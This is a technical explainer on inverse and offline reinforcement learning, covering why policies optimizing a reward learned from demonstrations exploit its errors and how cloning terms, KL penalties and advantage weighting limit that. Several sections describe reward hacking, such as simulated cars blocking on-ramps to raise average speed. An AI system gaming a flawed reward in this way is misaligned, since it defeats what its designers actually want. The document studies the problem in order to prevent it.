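# Keeping a Policy Near Its Demonstrator While Optimizing a Learned Reward

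## Why does optimizing a reward inferred from fixed demonstrations go wrong?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from recordings of a person or program (the demonstrator) performing a task. A reward function is a rule that gives behavior a numerical score, and the algorithm looks for one under which the recorded behavior makes sense. Further training can then produce a new policy, a rule for acting, that earns as high a score as possible. Nobody wrote down the reward in the typical cases that Kang (2026) lists in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*: workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments, and pilots flying helicopters.

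A reward inferred from demonstrations is reliable only for behavior close to those demonstrations. A policy that optimizes it strongly can earn a high reward for behavior the demonstrator would have hated. Engineers therefore often keep the new policy close to the demonstrator by training it partly to imitate, penalizing it for deviating, or ruling out actions the demonstrator never took. How well these methods work depends on what goes wrong without them.

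### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

In reinforcement learning, a task is a sequence of steps. At each step the learner observes a state $s$ (for a car, its speed and the traffic around it) and takes an action $a$ (such as braking), and the environment moves to a new state with some probability. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number for each state and action. The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

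The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ of a policy is the distribution of states and actions it visits when it runs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it, and the return $J$, as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big], \qquad J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only makes the weights add up to one. The right-hand side is therefore a weighted average of rewards, and the policy determines only the weights. Let $R$ be the true reward, which expresses what people want and which the learner never observes, and let $\hat R$ be the learned reward. For a policy $\pi$, $\hat R$ overestimates this average by $\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,(\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a))$. Because the weights $\mu_\pi$ depend on the policy, the same learned reward can be almost exactly right about one policy's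 return and enormously wrong about another's.

### Copying the behavior or inferring the reward

The simplest use of demonstrations is behavior cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. According to *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023), it works when the demonstrations cover enough of the task, but it cannot improve without querying the demonstrator again, and its errors compound. A small error takes the cloned policy into a state that the demonstrations do not contain, where another error is more likely.

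Inverse reinforcement learning takes a longer route. Many methods assume a noisily rational demonstrator, who takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the value of whatever follows. Fitting then means finding the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. In the widely used maximum-entropy version, which Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, set out, the quantity to minimize is

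$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{recordings}}[\hat R(\tau)]+\log Z,\qquad Z=\int \exp \hat R(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a whole trajectory. The left-hand term pushes reward up on the recordings. The term $\log Z$ adds up the reward of every possible trajectory and so pushes reward down elsewhere. What makes the extra work attractive is that a reward describes the aim of the task and leaves the motions open. It may carry over to situations nobody recorded, and a policy trained on it may outdo the demonstrator.

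### Which part is offline

"Offline" means the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital, which cannot run new experiments on past patients and has to learn from existing records. But a system that learns from demonstrations both infers a reward and optimizes a policy, and either step may be offline while the other is not.

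Nobody can compute $Z$ in large problems, so reward-learning algorithms estimate it from runs of a policy. They train the policy on the current reward, run it, compare the runs with the demonstrations, adjust the reward, and repeat. With live runs, this loop partly corrects itself. If the reward is too high in some region, the policy goes there, and the next update lowers the reward. Offline methods cannot use live runs. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) runs the policy in a dynamics model, a simulator estimated from the dataset. *BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) trains no explicit policy and alternates between reward updates and deliberately cautious value estimates on the static data.

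A learner can likewise optimize the final policy on the dataset, in a learned model or through live interaction. Watson and colleagues, for instance, derive a fixed reward from the cloned policy and then refine that policy with either online or offline data. Live interaction shows the learner what its actions lead to, but the environment returns no true reward, so a frozen reward that is wrong about some region stays wrong however much experience the policy gathers. Optimizing on the dataset or in a learned model adds a separate error about the consequences of actions. The two errors are easy to confuse because both appear as poor performance far from the data.

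### Many rewards fit the same behavior

A constant reward fits any demonstrations because every policy is optimal under it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, treat such rewards as a practical problem, since a solver may well return one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention another trivial fit, which assigns 0 to whatever the demonstrator did and −1 to everything else. Optimizing it reproduces the demonstrator's behavior but reveals nothing about the purpose of that behavior. Infinitely many other rewards between these two also fit the demonstrations.

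For a noisily rational demonstrator the leftover freedom has an exact form. Two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same policy if and only if some function $\Phi$ of the state satisfies

$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')],$$

a result that Kang traces to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. The difference hands out a bonus in each state and takes the discounted bonus back in the next. Over a whole run everything cancels except the bonus at the starting state, which no action can change. Where rewards may also depend on the next state, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations also leave open how the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes, so long as the average stays the same.

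This kind of ambiguity can be harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that if the data are unlimited, the assumed model of the demonstrator is right and the environment stays the same, the rewards that fit the demonstrations mostly lead to the same optimal policies.

Fixed datasets do not meet those conditions. An optimal demonstrator visits only some of the reachable states. Skalse and colleagues prove that the demonstrations leave the reward in the other states effectively unconstrained, except that it must not make leaving the visited region worthwhile. To satisfy that constraint, an algorithm has to know where the unrecorded actions lead, which cannot be learned from any number of recordings if the dataset does not cover those actions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the full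 set of fitting rewards is not learnable offline under partial coverage. The problem gets worse when the environment changes. If the reward can depend on the next state, a reward that fits perfectly under the original dynamics can take any value for state-action pairs whose dynamics have changed. A dynamics model learned from data is also an environment with somewhat different transitions, so the same problem seems to apply to optimizing inside one.

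### Errors off the data, and what an optimizer does with them

A neural network that learns a reward from a finite dataset has to generalize to states and actions the demonstrator never visited. These unvisited regions are large. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) describes the demonstrator's behavior as occupying "a quite limited region" of all states and actions. The paper treats this as an advantage, because data covering that region are enough to learn a reward that models the behavior. But a policy that is free to leave the region needs data with broader coverage. Yue and colleagues call the network's mistakes outside the data "reward extrapolation error".

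Reports differ on whether the learned reward is too high or too low outside the demonstrations. Park writes in an introduction, without measuring it, that existing methods often overestimate the reward of unseen actions. Szot and colleagues found something closer to the opposite in a small navigation task, where an agent has to reach the center of a plane and the dataset holds four trajectories. The maximum-entropy reward was high only near the demonstrated states and gave no useful guidance elsewhere, even though moving toward the goal is good from anywhere. The reward can also be wrong for demonstrated behavior. Kim and colleagues point out that when demonstrators are imperfect, likelihood fitting tends to give high reward to whatever they did often, whether or not it was good.

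So errors go both ways, but they do not average out under optimization. If the learned reward underrates an action, the optimized policy avoids it and misses an opportunity. If the learned reward overrates an action, the policy takes it. Suppose 100 unrecorded actions all have a true reward of 0, and the learned reward of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest learned reward among them will be about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 actions it will be about 3.9, though the true reward is still 0. Searching over more actions therefore finds a larger overestimate, and the data contain little evidence that would reveal it.

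### Three actions

One decision with three actions is enough to show the problem in numbers.

| Action | Demonstrator's probability | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.299 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.001 | 5 | −10 |

A driver behind a slow truck can stay behind it (A), wait for a clear stretch and overtake (B), or overtake on a blind bend (C). The true rewards are 1, 2 and −10, and the demonstrator chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, so its expected true reward is $0.70\times1+0.299\times2-0.001\times10=1.288$. The demonstrator is flawed, since always choosing B would earn 2. An unconstrained optimizer of the learned reward always chooses C, which has a learned reward of 5 but a true reward of −10.

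The learned reward looks very accurate on the demonstrator's behavior. It gives the demonstrator 1.303 against a true 1.288, because the demonstrator takes C with probability 0.001, so the error of 15 on C adds 0.015. For a policy that always takes C, the learned reward is off by the full 15. Checking it against more recordings would not help much, because C appears once on average in 1,000 recorded decisions, and with probability 0.37 it does not appear at all.

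A reward fitted to this decision alone would never give C the learned value of 5. With one decision and a noisily rational demonstrator, differences in reward equal differences in log-probability, so B would come out 0.85 below A, and C 6.55 below A. The table therefore assumes a reward that generalizes from other decisions. A reward fitted to thousands of driving choices may have correctly captured that drivers like to make progress. Applied to the truck, this generalization improves on the demonstrator by ranking B above A, but it also ranks C above both, which is a disastrous error.

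The word for what happens with C is reward exploitation: optimizing the learned reward until the true reward falls below what a reference policy earns, or

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R).$$

The reference policy is the one from which a constraint measures distance. It is usually the cloned policy, because the demonstrator's own probabilities are unknown; in the example, we assume the clone is exact. The definition follows Laidlaw and colleagues, who call the phenomenon reward hacking and the reference a base policy. They also require the reward to correlate with the true one on the base policy's behavior. They set the threshold at the base policy's true reward because below it the designer would have done better to deploy the base policy. A policy that disappoints but stays above the threshold does not count. In the example, a policy that chooses C with probability $p$ and B otherwise has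 a true reward of $2-12p$, which drops below the reference policy's 1.288 once $p$ passes about 0.06. Its learned reward, $2+3p$, rises throughout, so you cannot tell from the learned reward alone when the policy crosses the threshold.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured what happens to the true reward when a policy optimizes a hand-written one in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the policy controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The hand-written reward is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. When the policy optimized speed without any constraint, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars on the ramps standing still. True reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. In an insulin-dosing simulator whose hand-written reward prioritized the cost of insulin,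 it fell from −72,600 to −599,000. The true reward ended below the base policy's in all five environments, typically through states and actions that the base policy was very unlikely to reach. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimizing an imperfect reward past some critical point often lowers true performance.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

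None of the five environments uses a reward inferred from demonstrations. Four rewards are hand-written, and the fifth, for a language model, is learned from human preferences. Much of the evidence on exploitation comes from these two kinds of reward. Hand-written rewards are wrong where their designer left something out. Preference-based rewards are more similar to demonstration-based ones, because both come from fitting a model to human data, but the data differ in important ways.

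In preference learning, a person sees two pieces of behavior and says which is better. The usual model assumes that the person prefers the first with probability $\exp G_1/(\exp G_1+\exp G_2)$, where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two returns, and the algorithm fits a reward to the answers. A comparison can include bad behavior, so if C appears in a pair, the rater rejects it and the learned reward for C falls. Demonstrations, by contrast, show only that C is rare, which could be because it is dangerous or because it never occurred to the driver.

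Comparisons can also determine the reward more precisely. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons between fragments of behavior determine a unique reward for every transition that can occur, eliminating the free function $\Phi$, if raters err exactly as the formula assumes. Real raters do not follow the formula exactly. If they never erred, their answers would reveal only an ordering of the fragments, and more rewards would fit.

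The reference policy also differs. In language-model training, the outputs that raters compare can come from the same model that serves as the reference, and its probabilities are available exactly. A human driver's probabilities aren't available exactly, so a cloned policy stands in for the driver. The cloned policy has its own errors, which are likely to be worst in the regions the driver never visited, where the learned reward is also worst.

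The selection effect carries over from rewards learned from comparisons to rewards inferred from demonstrations, because it does not depend on where a reward came from. Some of the evidence about reusing a frozen reward probably carries over too. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that a preference-based reward can look adequate for the policy trained alongside it and still fail to train a new policy from scratch. But how far a policy can move before its true reward falls depends on where the learned reward's errors lie and how large they are, and comparisons and demonstrations lead to errors in different places. So a penalty weight that works for a chatbot trained on comparisons is weak evidence about the right weight for a driving policy trained on recordings.

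## In what ways can a policy be held near the demonstrator?

Most of the methods come from offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset lists the true reward of every recorded step. Researchers designed them to limit errors in estimated action values rather than errors in the reward. An offline learner has to estimate the value of actions that nobody recorded, and the policy moves toward the ones it overestimates. Staying near the data helps with both kinds of error. But the benchmark scores below come from experiments with a correct reward (except where noted), so they are only indirect evidence about rewards inferred from demonstrations.

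Nearly all the methods train two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

### Adding a cloning term

The simplest method adds a penalty for differing from the recorded action. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an existing algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles, and changed the actor's objective to

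$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\frac1N\sum_i|Q(s_i,a_i)|}.$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset and $\pi(s)$ is the single action the actor chooses. The method is called TD3+BC. The denominator of $\lambda$ corrects for the different scales of the two terms. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared difference is at most 4, whereas $Q$ grows with the size of the rewards. Dividing by the average size of $Q$ lets the same $\alpha$ work for many tasks.

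Fujimoto and Gu used $\alpha=2.5$ by default. They found almost no difference between 2 and 3, but scores began to fall on some tasks at 1, which is closer to imitation, and at 4, which is closer to unconstrained optimization. However, *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports better results with 0.2 for two-handed manipulation.

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended TD3+BC into an algorithm called ReBRAC. It gives the actor's penalty and the critic's penalty separate weights, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The critic's penalty lowers its estimate of the next state's value when the actor's next action differs from the recorded one. They removed one component at a time and measured the average score on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated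 robots. The full algorithm scored 72.2, compared with 71.5 without the critic's penalty and 11.4 without the actor's.

Removing layer normalization, which rescales the critic's internal signals, also cut the score, to 38.0. So part of the protection came from a critic that extrapolates less wildly, which doesn't help when the reward itself is wrong.

### TD3+BC on a relabeled dataset, step by step

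To use TD3+BC with a learned reward, an engineer fills in the dataset's missing reward column. *HAD-Gen* (2025), a method for generating simulated traffic scenarios, pre-trains its driving policies with TD3+BC on reward functions reconstructed from driving data.

1. Freeze the learned reward $\hat R$. For every recorded transition from $s$ through action $a$ to $s'$, compute $\hat r=\hat R(s,a)$ and store it with the transition.
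2. Shift and scale each feature of the state so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the dataset. Fujimoto and Gu found that this makes the policy more stable.
3. Create an actor, two critics and a slowly changing copy of each, marked below with a bar.
4. Draw a batch of transitions. For each one, compute the value the critics should have predicted, which *SelfBC* (2024) gives as
$$y=\hat r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i(s',a'),\qquad a'=\bar\pi(s')+\text{clipped noise},$$
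with the learned $\hat r$ in place of the recorded reward. Taking the lower of two estimates reduces overestimation.
5. Adjust both critics to reduce $(Q_i(s,a)-y)^2$.
6. On some rounds only, since TD3 updates the actor less often than the critics, compute $\lambda$ from the batch and adjust the actor to increase the objective above.
7. Move the copies slightly toward the current networks and go back to step 4. Fujimoto and Gu trained for a million steps.

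Suppose the recorded action in some state is 0.2, the average size of $Q$ is 50, and the critic's estimate rises by 10 for each unit of action. With $\alpha=2.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.05. The objective is highest where the slope of the value term, $0.05\times10$, equals the slope of the penalty, $2(\pi(s)-0.2)$, so the actor outputs 0.45. With $\alpha=0.2$, it would output 0.22.

The rescaling also makes the strength of the constraint depend on the learned reward's offset. In a task that runs indefinitely, adding 1 to every reward changes no preference between behaviors and cannot be detected from demonstrations. But with a discount factor of 0.99, it adds 100 to every value. The average size of $Q$ rises from 50 to 150, $\lambda$ falls to a third of its previous value, and the actor chooses 0.28 instead of 0.45. Two learned rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can therefore produce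 quite different constraint strengths at the same $\alpha$. Anyone who uses a published value of $\alpha$ should first fix the offset of the learned reward.

Step 1 also gives some protection against errors in the learned reward, because it evaluates the reward network only at recorded states and actions. In the example of the driver behind a slow truck, the learned reward of 5 for overtaking on a blind bend (action C) enters training only if the dataset contains C. Otherwise, the critic estimates C's value from the labels of other actions. That estimate may be just as wrong, but the cloning term limits how far the actor can follow it. A learner that trains in a dynamics model or through live interaction loses this protection, because it also evaluates the reward network on the policy's own actions. A learner that relabels a larger dataset containing behavior unlike the demonstrator's loses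 it too.

### When the average of two good actions is bad

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. Half of the recorded drivers steer left (−1), half steer right (+1), and nobody drives straight on (0). For any choice of action $\pi(s)$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_a[(\pi(s)-a)^2]=(\pi(s)-\bar a)^2+\operatorname{Var}(a),$$

where $\bar a$ is the drivers' mean action. The cloning term therefore pulls the actor toward the mean, which is 0 and hits the obstacle. Driving straight on costs 1, while steering fully left or right costs 2, because it matches half of the recordings exactly and misses the other half by 2.

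The value term can overcome this pull. With $\alpha=2.5$, it does so if the critic's estimate for swerving exceeds its estimate for driving straight on into a collision by more than 0.4 times the average size of $Q$. But nobody recorded a collision, so the estimate for driving straight on is an extrapolation.

A policy that can represent several peaks does not have to compromise between them. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) uses a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into actions through reversible steps and so gives the exact probability of any action. Its cloning term adds the negative log-probability of the recorded action to the squared and absolute errors of a sampled action. The log-probability term favors keeping both peaks, but squared error alone still favors the mean even with this kind of policy, so the relative weights of the terms matter. The paper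 describes the combination as empirical and does not derive it from theory.

### Penalizing a divergence

Instead of comparing single actions, a penalty can compare the policy's whole distribution of actions with the reference policy's. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set up a common framework, BRAC, for testing such penalties. The designer chooses a divergence $D$ and a weight $\alpha$, and applies the penalty in one of two places. Policy regularization puts it only in the actor's objective:

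$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\alpha D(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

A value penalty also subtracts $\alpha D$ from the reward at every future step, so the critic learns

$$V(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha D(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

The value penalty lowers an action's estimated value if the action leads to states where the policy will deviate from the demonstrator. Policy regularization penalizes only the deviation in the current state.

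Experiments disagree about whether the value penalty is worth using. Wu and colleagues found it slightly better than policy regularization on four simulated robots, though slightly more sensitive to its settings. *FOCAL* (2020) reports that on complex tasks the value penalty usually needed an extremely large weight, which produced large negative values and unstable training, while policy regularization kept the values realistic. ReBRAC lost under 1% of its score without the critic's penalty, and Tarasov and Katzschmann dropped that penalty from its successor. The actor's penalty is therefore the one to keep, but *BRAC+* (2021) proves that the learned values can diverge even when the policy update is regularized, and adds a further penalty on the critic's gradient.

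### The two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so a designer has to choose which distribution to average over:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})&=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right],\\
\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)&=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right].
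\end{aligned}$$

Reverse KL is large when the policy takes actions that are rare under the reference, while forward KL is large when the policy rarely takes actions that are common under the reference.

To see the difference at the obstacle, suppose the reference steers near −1 or +1 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each, and the policy is a single bell curve. The policy can center on one peak, or it can center on 0 and spread wide enough to cover both.

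| Policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow curve on one peak | 0.69 | 24.3 |
| Wide curve over both peaks | 3.7 | 0.94 |

When there are two good actions, reverse KL lets the policy settle on one and give up the other, whereas forward KL makes a single bell curve cover both, including the actions between them that lead to a collision.

Ordinary cloning by maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL, which penalizes a policy heavily for dropping the demonstrator's habits but only lightly for adding a disastrous one. A likelihood term is therefore a weak barrier against reward exploitation. For example, a policy that behaves like the truck driver half of the time and overtakes on the blind bend the other half has a true reward of about −4.4, against the driver's 1.288. Its forward KL is only 0.69, because every action the driver takes still has half its old probability, while its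 reverse KL is 2.8.

Wu and colleagues compared KL with two distances based on how far apart samples lie, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Wasserstein distance. None of the three was consistently better than the others. They suggest this is because their datasets varied more in the states visited than in the actions taken from one state. A dataset with sharply different actions in the same state, as in the obstacle example, would better test whether the choice of measure matters.

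### The reference is an estimate

Computing reverse KL requires the demonstrator's probability for each action the policy proposes. Datasets often don't include these probabilities, even when the demonstrator is software, so Wu and colleagues train a cloned policy by maximum likelihood and measure distance from the clone. If several people made the recordings, the clone represents a mixture of their behavior, which may not match how any of them drives.

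The clone's errors on rare actions can weaken the penalty. A policy that always took C would have a reverse KL of 6.9 from the truck driver. If the clone wrongly gives C a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the reverse KL falls to 4.6, which weakens the constraint on the very action it should rule out. Better density models help. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, because practical regularization depends on an accurate model of the demonstrator. But even an expressive model has few examples of rare actions to learn from.

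Some methods avoid estimating these probabilities. Wu and colleagues tried a version of KL that trains an auxiliary network to distinguish the policy's actions from recorded ones, but it seemed more sensitive to its settings. TD3+BC compares the actor's actions directly with the recorded ones. Those recorded actions are still its only information about the demonstrator, and in a continuous state space most states appear only once in the data.

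### Weighting the recorded actions

Another way to avoid a separate reference model is to keep cloning, but copy some recorded actions more strongly than others. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR), train the actor on

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better the action is than average behavior in that state, and $\beta$ is a temperature. A very large $\beta$ makes all weights equal and gives plain cloning. A small one concentrates the copying on the actions with the highest estimated advantage.

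The formula comes from a constrained optimization problem. Peng and colleagues maximize expected advantage while limiting the average reverse KL from the policy that collected the data to at most $\epsilon$. The exact solution multiplies that policy's probabilities by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. They then fit a network to this solution with forward KL, which requires only samples from the dataset. This fitting step brings back the covering behavior. If left and right have equal advantage, a single bell curve trained this way again centers on the obstacle.

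AWR estimates advantages from the returns of recorded trajectories. AWAC (Nair, Gupta et al., 2020), designed for offline training followed by online fine-tuning, instead uses a critic that estimates the value of the current policy. The critic makes better use of the data, but its estimates depend on actions that aren't in the data.

With a learned reward, the weights can magnify a rare mistake. In the truck example, the demonstrator's average learned reward is 1.303, so at $\beta=1$ a recorded overtaking in a clear stretch (B) gets a weight of about 2 and a recorded C gets about 40. At $\beta=0.5$, C's weight is about 1,600. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones destabilize training, and the cap also limits this magnification. If C is absent from the recordings, weighted cloning gives it no weight.

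In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) train policies that take a desired return as an input, and weight whole trajectories by their returns. Some such policies fail when the desired return exceeds the best in the dataset, so the training loss includes a squared-error term that keeps the actions chosen for very high desired returns close to those in the best recorded trajectories.

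### Starting from the cloned policy

The actor can also start as a cloned policy and then train with no penalty for moving away from it. Each update changes the actor by a limited amount, so stopping early keeps it near the clone, and the number of updates determines how strong the constraint is. This control is crude because a small change in the network's parameters can alter behavior greatly in one state and hardly at all in another. The learned reward is also no guide to when to stop. Fujimoto and Gu found that even with a correct reward and a cloning term, the scores of offline-trained policies varied considerably over the last ten evaluations of a run.

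Initializing a policy by cloning the demonstrator often gives little lasting benefit if later training doesn't keep the policy near the demonstrator. Nair and colleagues pre-trained a policy by cloning, then trained it on the true reward with a standard actor-critic algorithm. Performance dropped at first, and later progress resembled learning from scratch.

*Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (Jena, Liu and Sycara, 2020) reports the same result with a learned reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell the policy's behavior from the demonstrator's, and rewards the policy for behavior the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. Cloning before running GAIL did worse than GAIL from scratch on four of five simulated tasks and equally well on the fifth. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average return was 14 with cloning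 first and 3,036 from scratch.

Two designs protect the cloned policy better. Watson and colleagues construct their reward so that the cloned policy is already optimal for it, so the first updates are not pushed to undo the cloning. Tarasov and Katzschmann train the actor by cloning for 100,000 updates, then freeze it for 200,000 more while they train the critic. Only then do they train both, so the actor is never updated using an untrained critic.

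Jena and colleagues' own solution mixes the two losses throughout training:

$$L_t=\alpha_t L_{\text{cloning}}+(1-\alpha_t)L_{\text{GAIL}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ starts near 1 and halves every ten iterations. This version did as well as plain GAIL or better on all five tasks, with a return of 3,554 on Hopper. But after 100 iterations the cloning weight is about 0.001, so it speeds up early learning without constraining the final policy. GAIL tolerates this because live runs keep correcting its reward. With a frozen reward, the weight would have to stay above zero. Watson and colleagues add that such mixtures need careful weighting and lack convergence guarantees.

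### Penalty or budget

A penalty subtracts from the objective a fixed multiple of the policy's distance from the demonstrator. A budget caps that distance at $\epsilon$ and does not penalize it below the cap. In a given problem the two are largely interchangeable, since each binding budget corresponds to some penalty weight.

A penalty and a budget behave differently when the reward changes. If the learned reward for C were 50 instead of 5, a penalty weight that had kept the policy away from C might no longer be enough. A KL budget would allow the same distance in both cases, and rescaling the reward would not change it. This is an advantage when nobody knows how large the reward errors are. However, a budget on the average over states can allow large deviations in a few of them. If every state resembled the truck example, an average reverse KL of 0.1 would permit a policy to take C every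 time in about 1.4% of states and copy the demonstrator in the rest.

Most algorithms enforce a limit on the policy's distance from the demonstrator by adjusting a penalty weight during training, raising it whenever the policy exceeds the limit. Wu and colleagues examined BEAR, an earlier algorithm that does this with MMD. At the recommended limit, the policy almost never met it and the weight kept growing, so BEAR was in effect using a large penalty. A fixed weight did modestly better. Peng and colleagues also replaced an adaptive $\beta$ with a constant and found that it worked.

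The constants have no common convention. The same Greek letter can tighten one method and loosen another.

| Method | Constant | Raising it | Limiting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Value weight $\alpha$ | Loosens | 0 gives pure cloning |
| ReBRAC | Penalty weights $\beta_1,\beta_2$ | Tightens | 0 removes the constraint |
| BRAC | Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Tightens | 0 removes the constraint |
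| AWR, AWAC | Temperature ($\beta$ in AWR, $\lambda$ in AWAC) | Tightens | Very large gives pure cloning |
| Divergence budget | Limit $\epsilon$ | Loosens | 0 gives the reference policy |
| Cloning with GAIL | Mixing weight $\alpha_t$ | Tightens | 1 gives pure cloning |
| Early stopping | Number of updates | Loosens | 0 gives the cloned policy |

### Which regularizers hold up in recent comparisons

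Published rankings of these methods are less trustworthy than they look. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that many researchers tune an "offline" algorithm by running its policies in the real environment, often without reporting how many runs they used. The paper's protocol fixes each method's range of settings across all datasets. It then simulates an engineer who has eight trained policies, tries them one episode at a time, and picks the one that seems best.

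Under this protocol, Jackson and colleagues developed TD3-AWR, which keeps TD3's value term and replaces the plain cloning term with an advantage-weighted one. They report that it substantially outperformed established methods. This suggests that giving more weight to the better recorded actions can work better than copying all recorded actions equally, at least when the advantages come from a correct reward.

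In ReBRAC-v2, Tarasov and Katzschmann kept the cloning term unweighted and updated nearly everything else. The method averaged 74.8 across ten categories of OGBench, a newer and harder set of simulated tasks, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. Its cloning term, a mixture of likelihood, squared error and absolute error, also beat simpler alternatives even when those were retuned. The 22-point lead cannot be credited to the cloning term alone, because the policy network, critics, optimizer and training schedule also changed.

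One component behind that lead could do harm when the reward is learned. When ReBRAC-v2 acts, it samples 32 candidate actions, adjusts each to raise its estimated value, and takes the one the critics rate highest. This search happens after training, so no cloning term constrains it. If the critics were trained on a wrong reward, the search favors actions whose value they overestimate.

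## How does a divergence penalty limit exploitation?

The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula, so it is possible to calculate how much exploitation the penalty prevents. Take a single decision, such as the one facing the driver behind the slow truck, and let the policy maximize

$$F(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\hat R(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected learned reward. The second is the reverse KL from the reference policy, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. (Several of the papers below divide the KL by $\beta$ instead, which reverses the meaning of the constant.) The maximum is at

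$$\pi_\beta(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\beta}.$$

Exponential tilting multiplies each action's reference probability by $\exp(\hat R(a)/\beta)$, then divides the results by their total so that they add up to one.

To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $\hat R(a)=\beta\log(\pi_\beta(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))+\beta\log Z_\beta$. Substituting this into $F$ cancels the reference policy and leaves

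$$F(\pi)=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so the tilted policy $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories. The proof applies directly when the policy alone determines the trajectory, as when a language model writes text. In a random environment, the policy does not control what happens after it acts, so a long-run value, which includes later rewards and penalties, replaces the immediate reward in the exponent.

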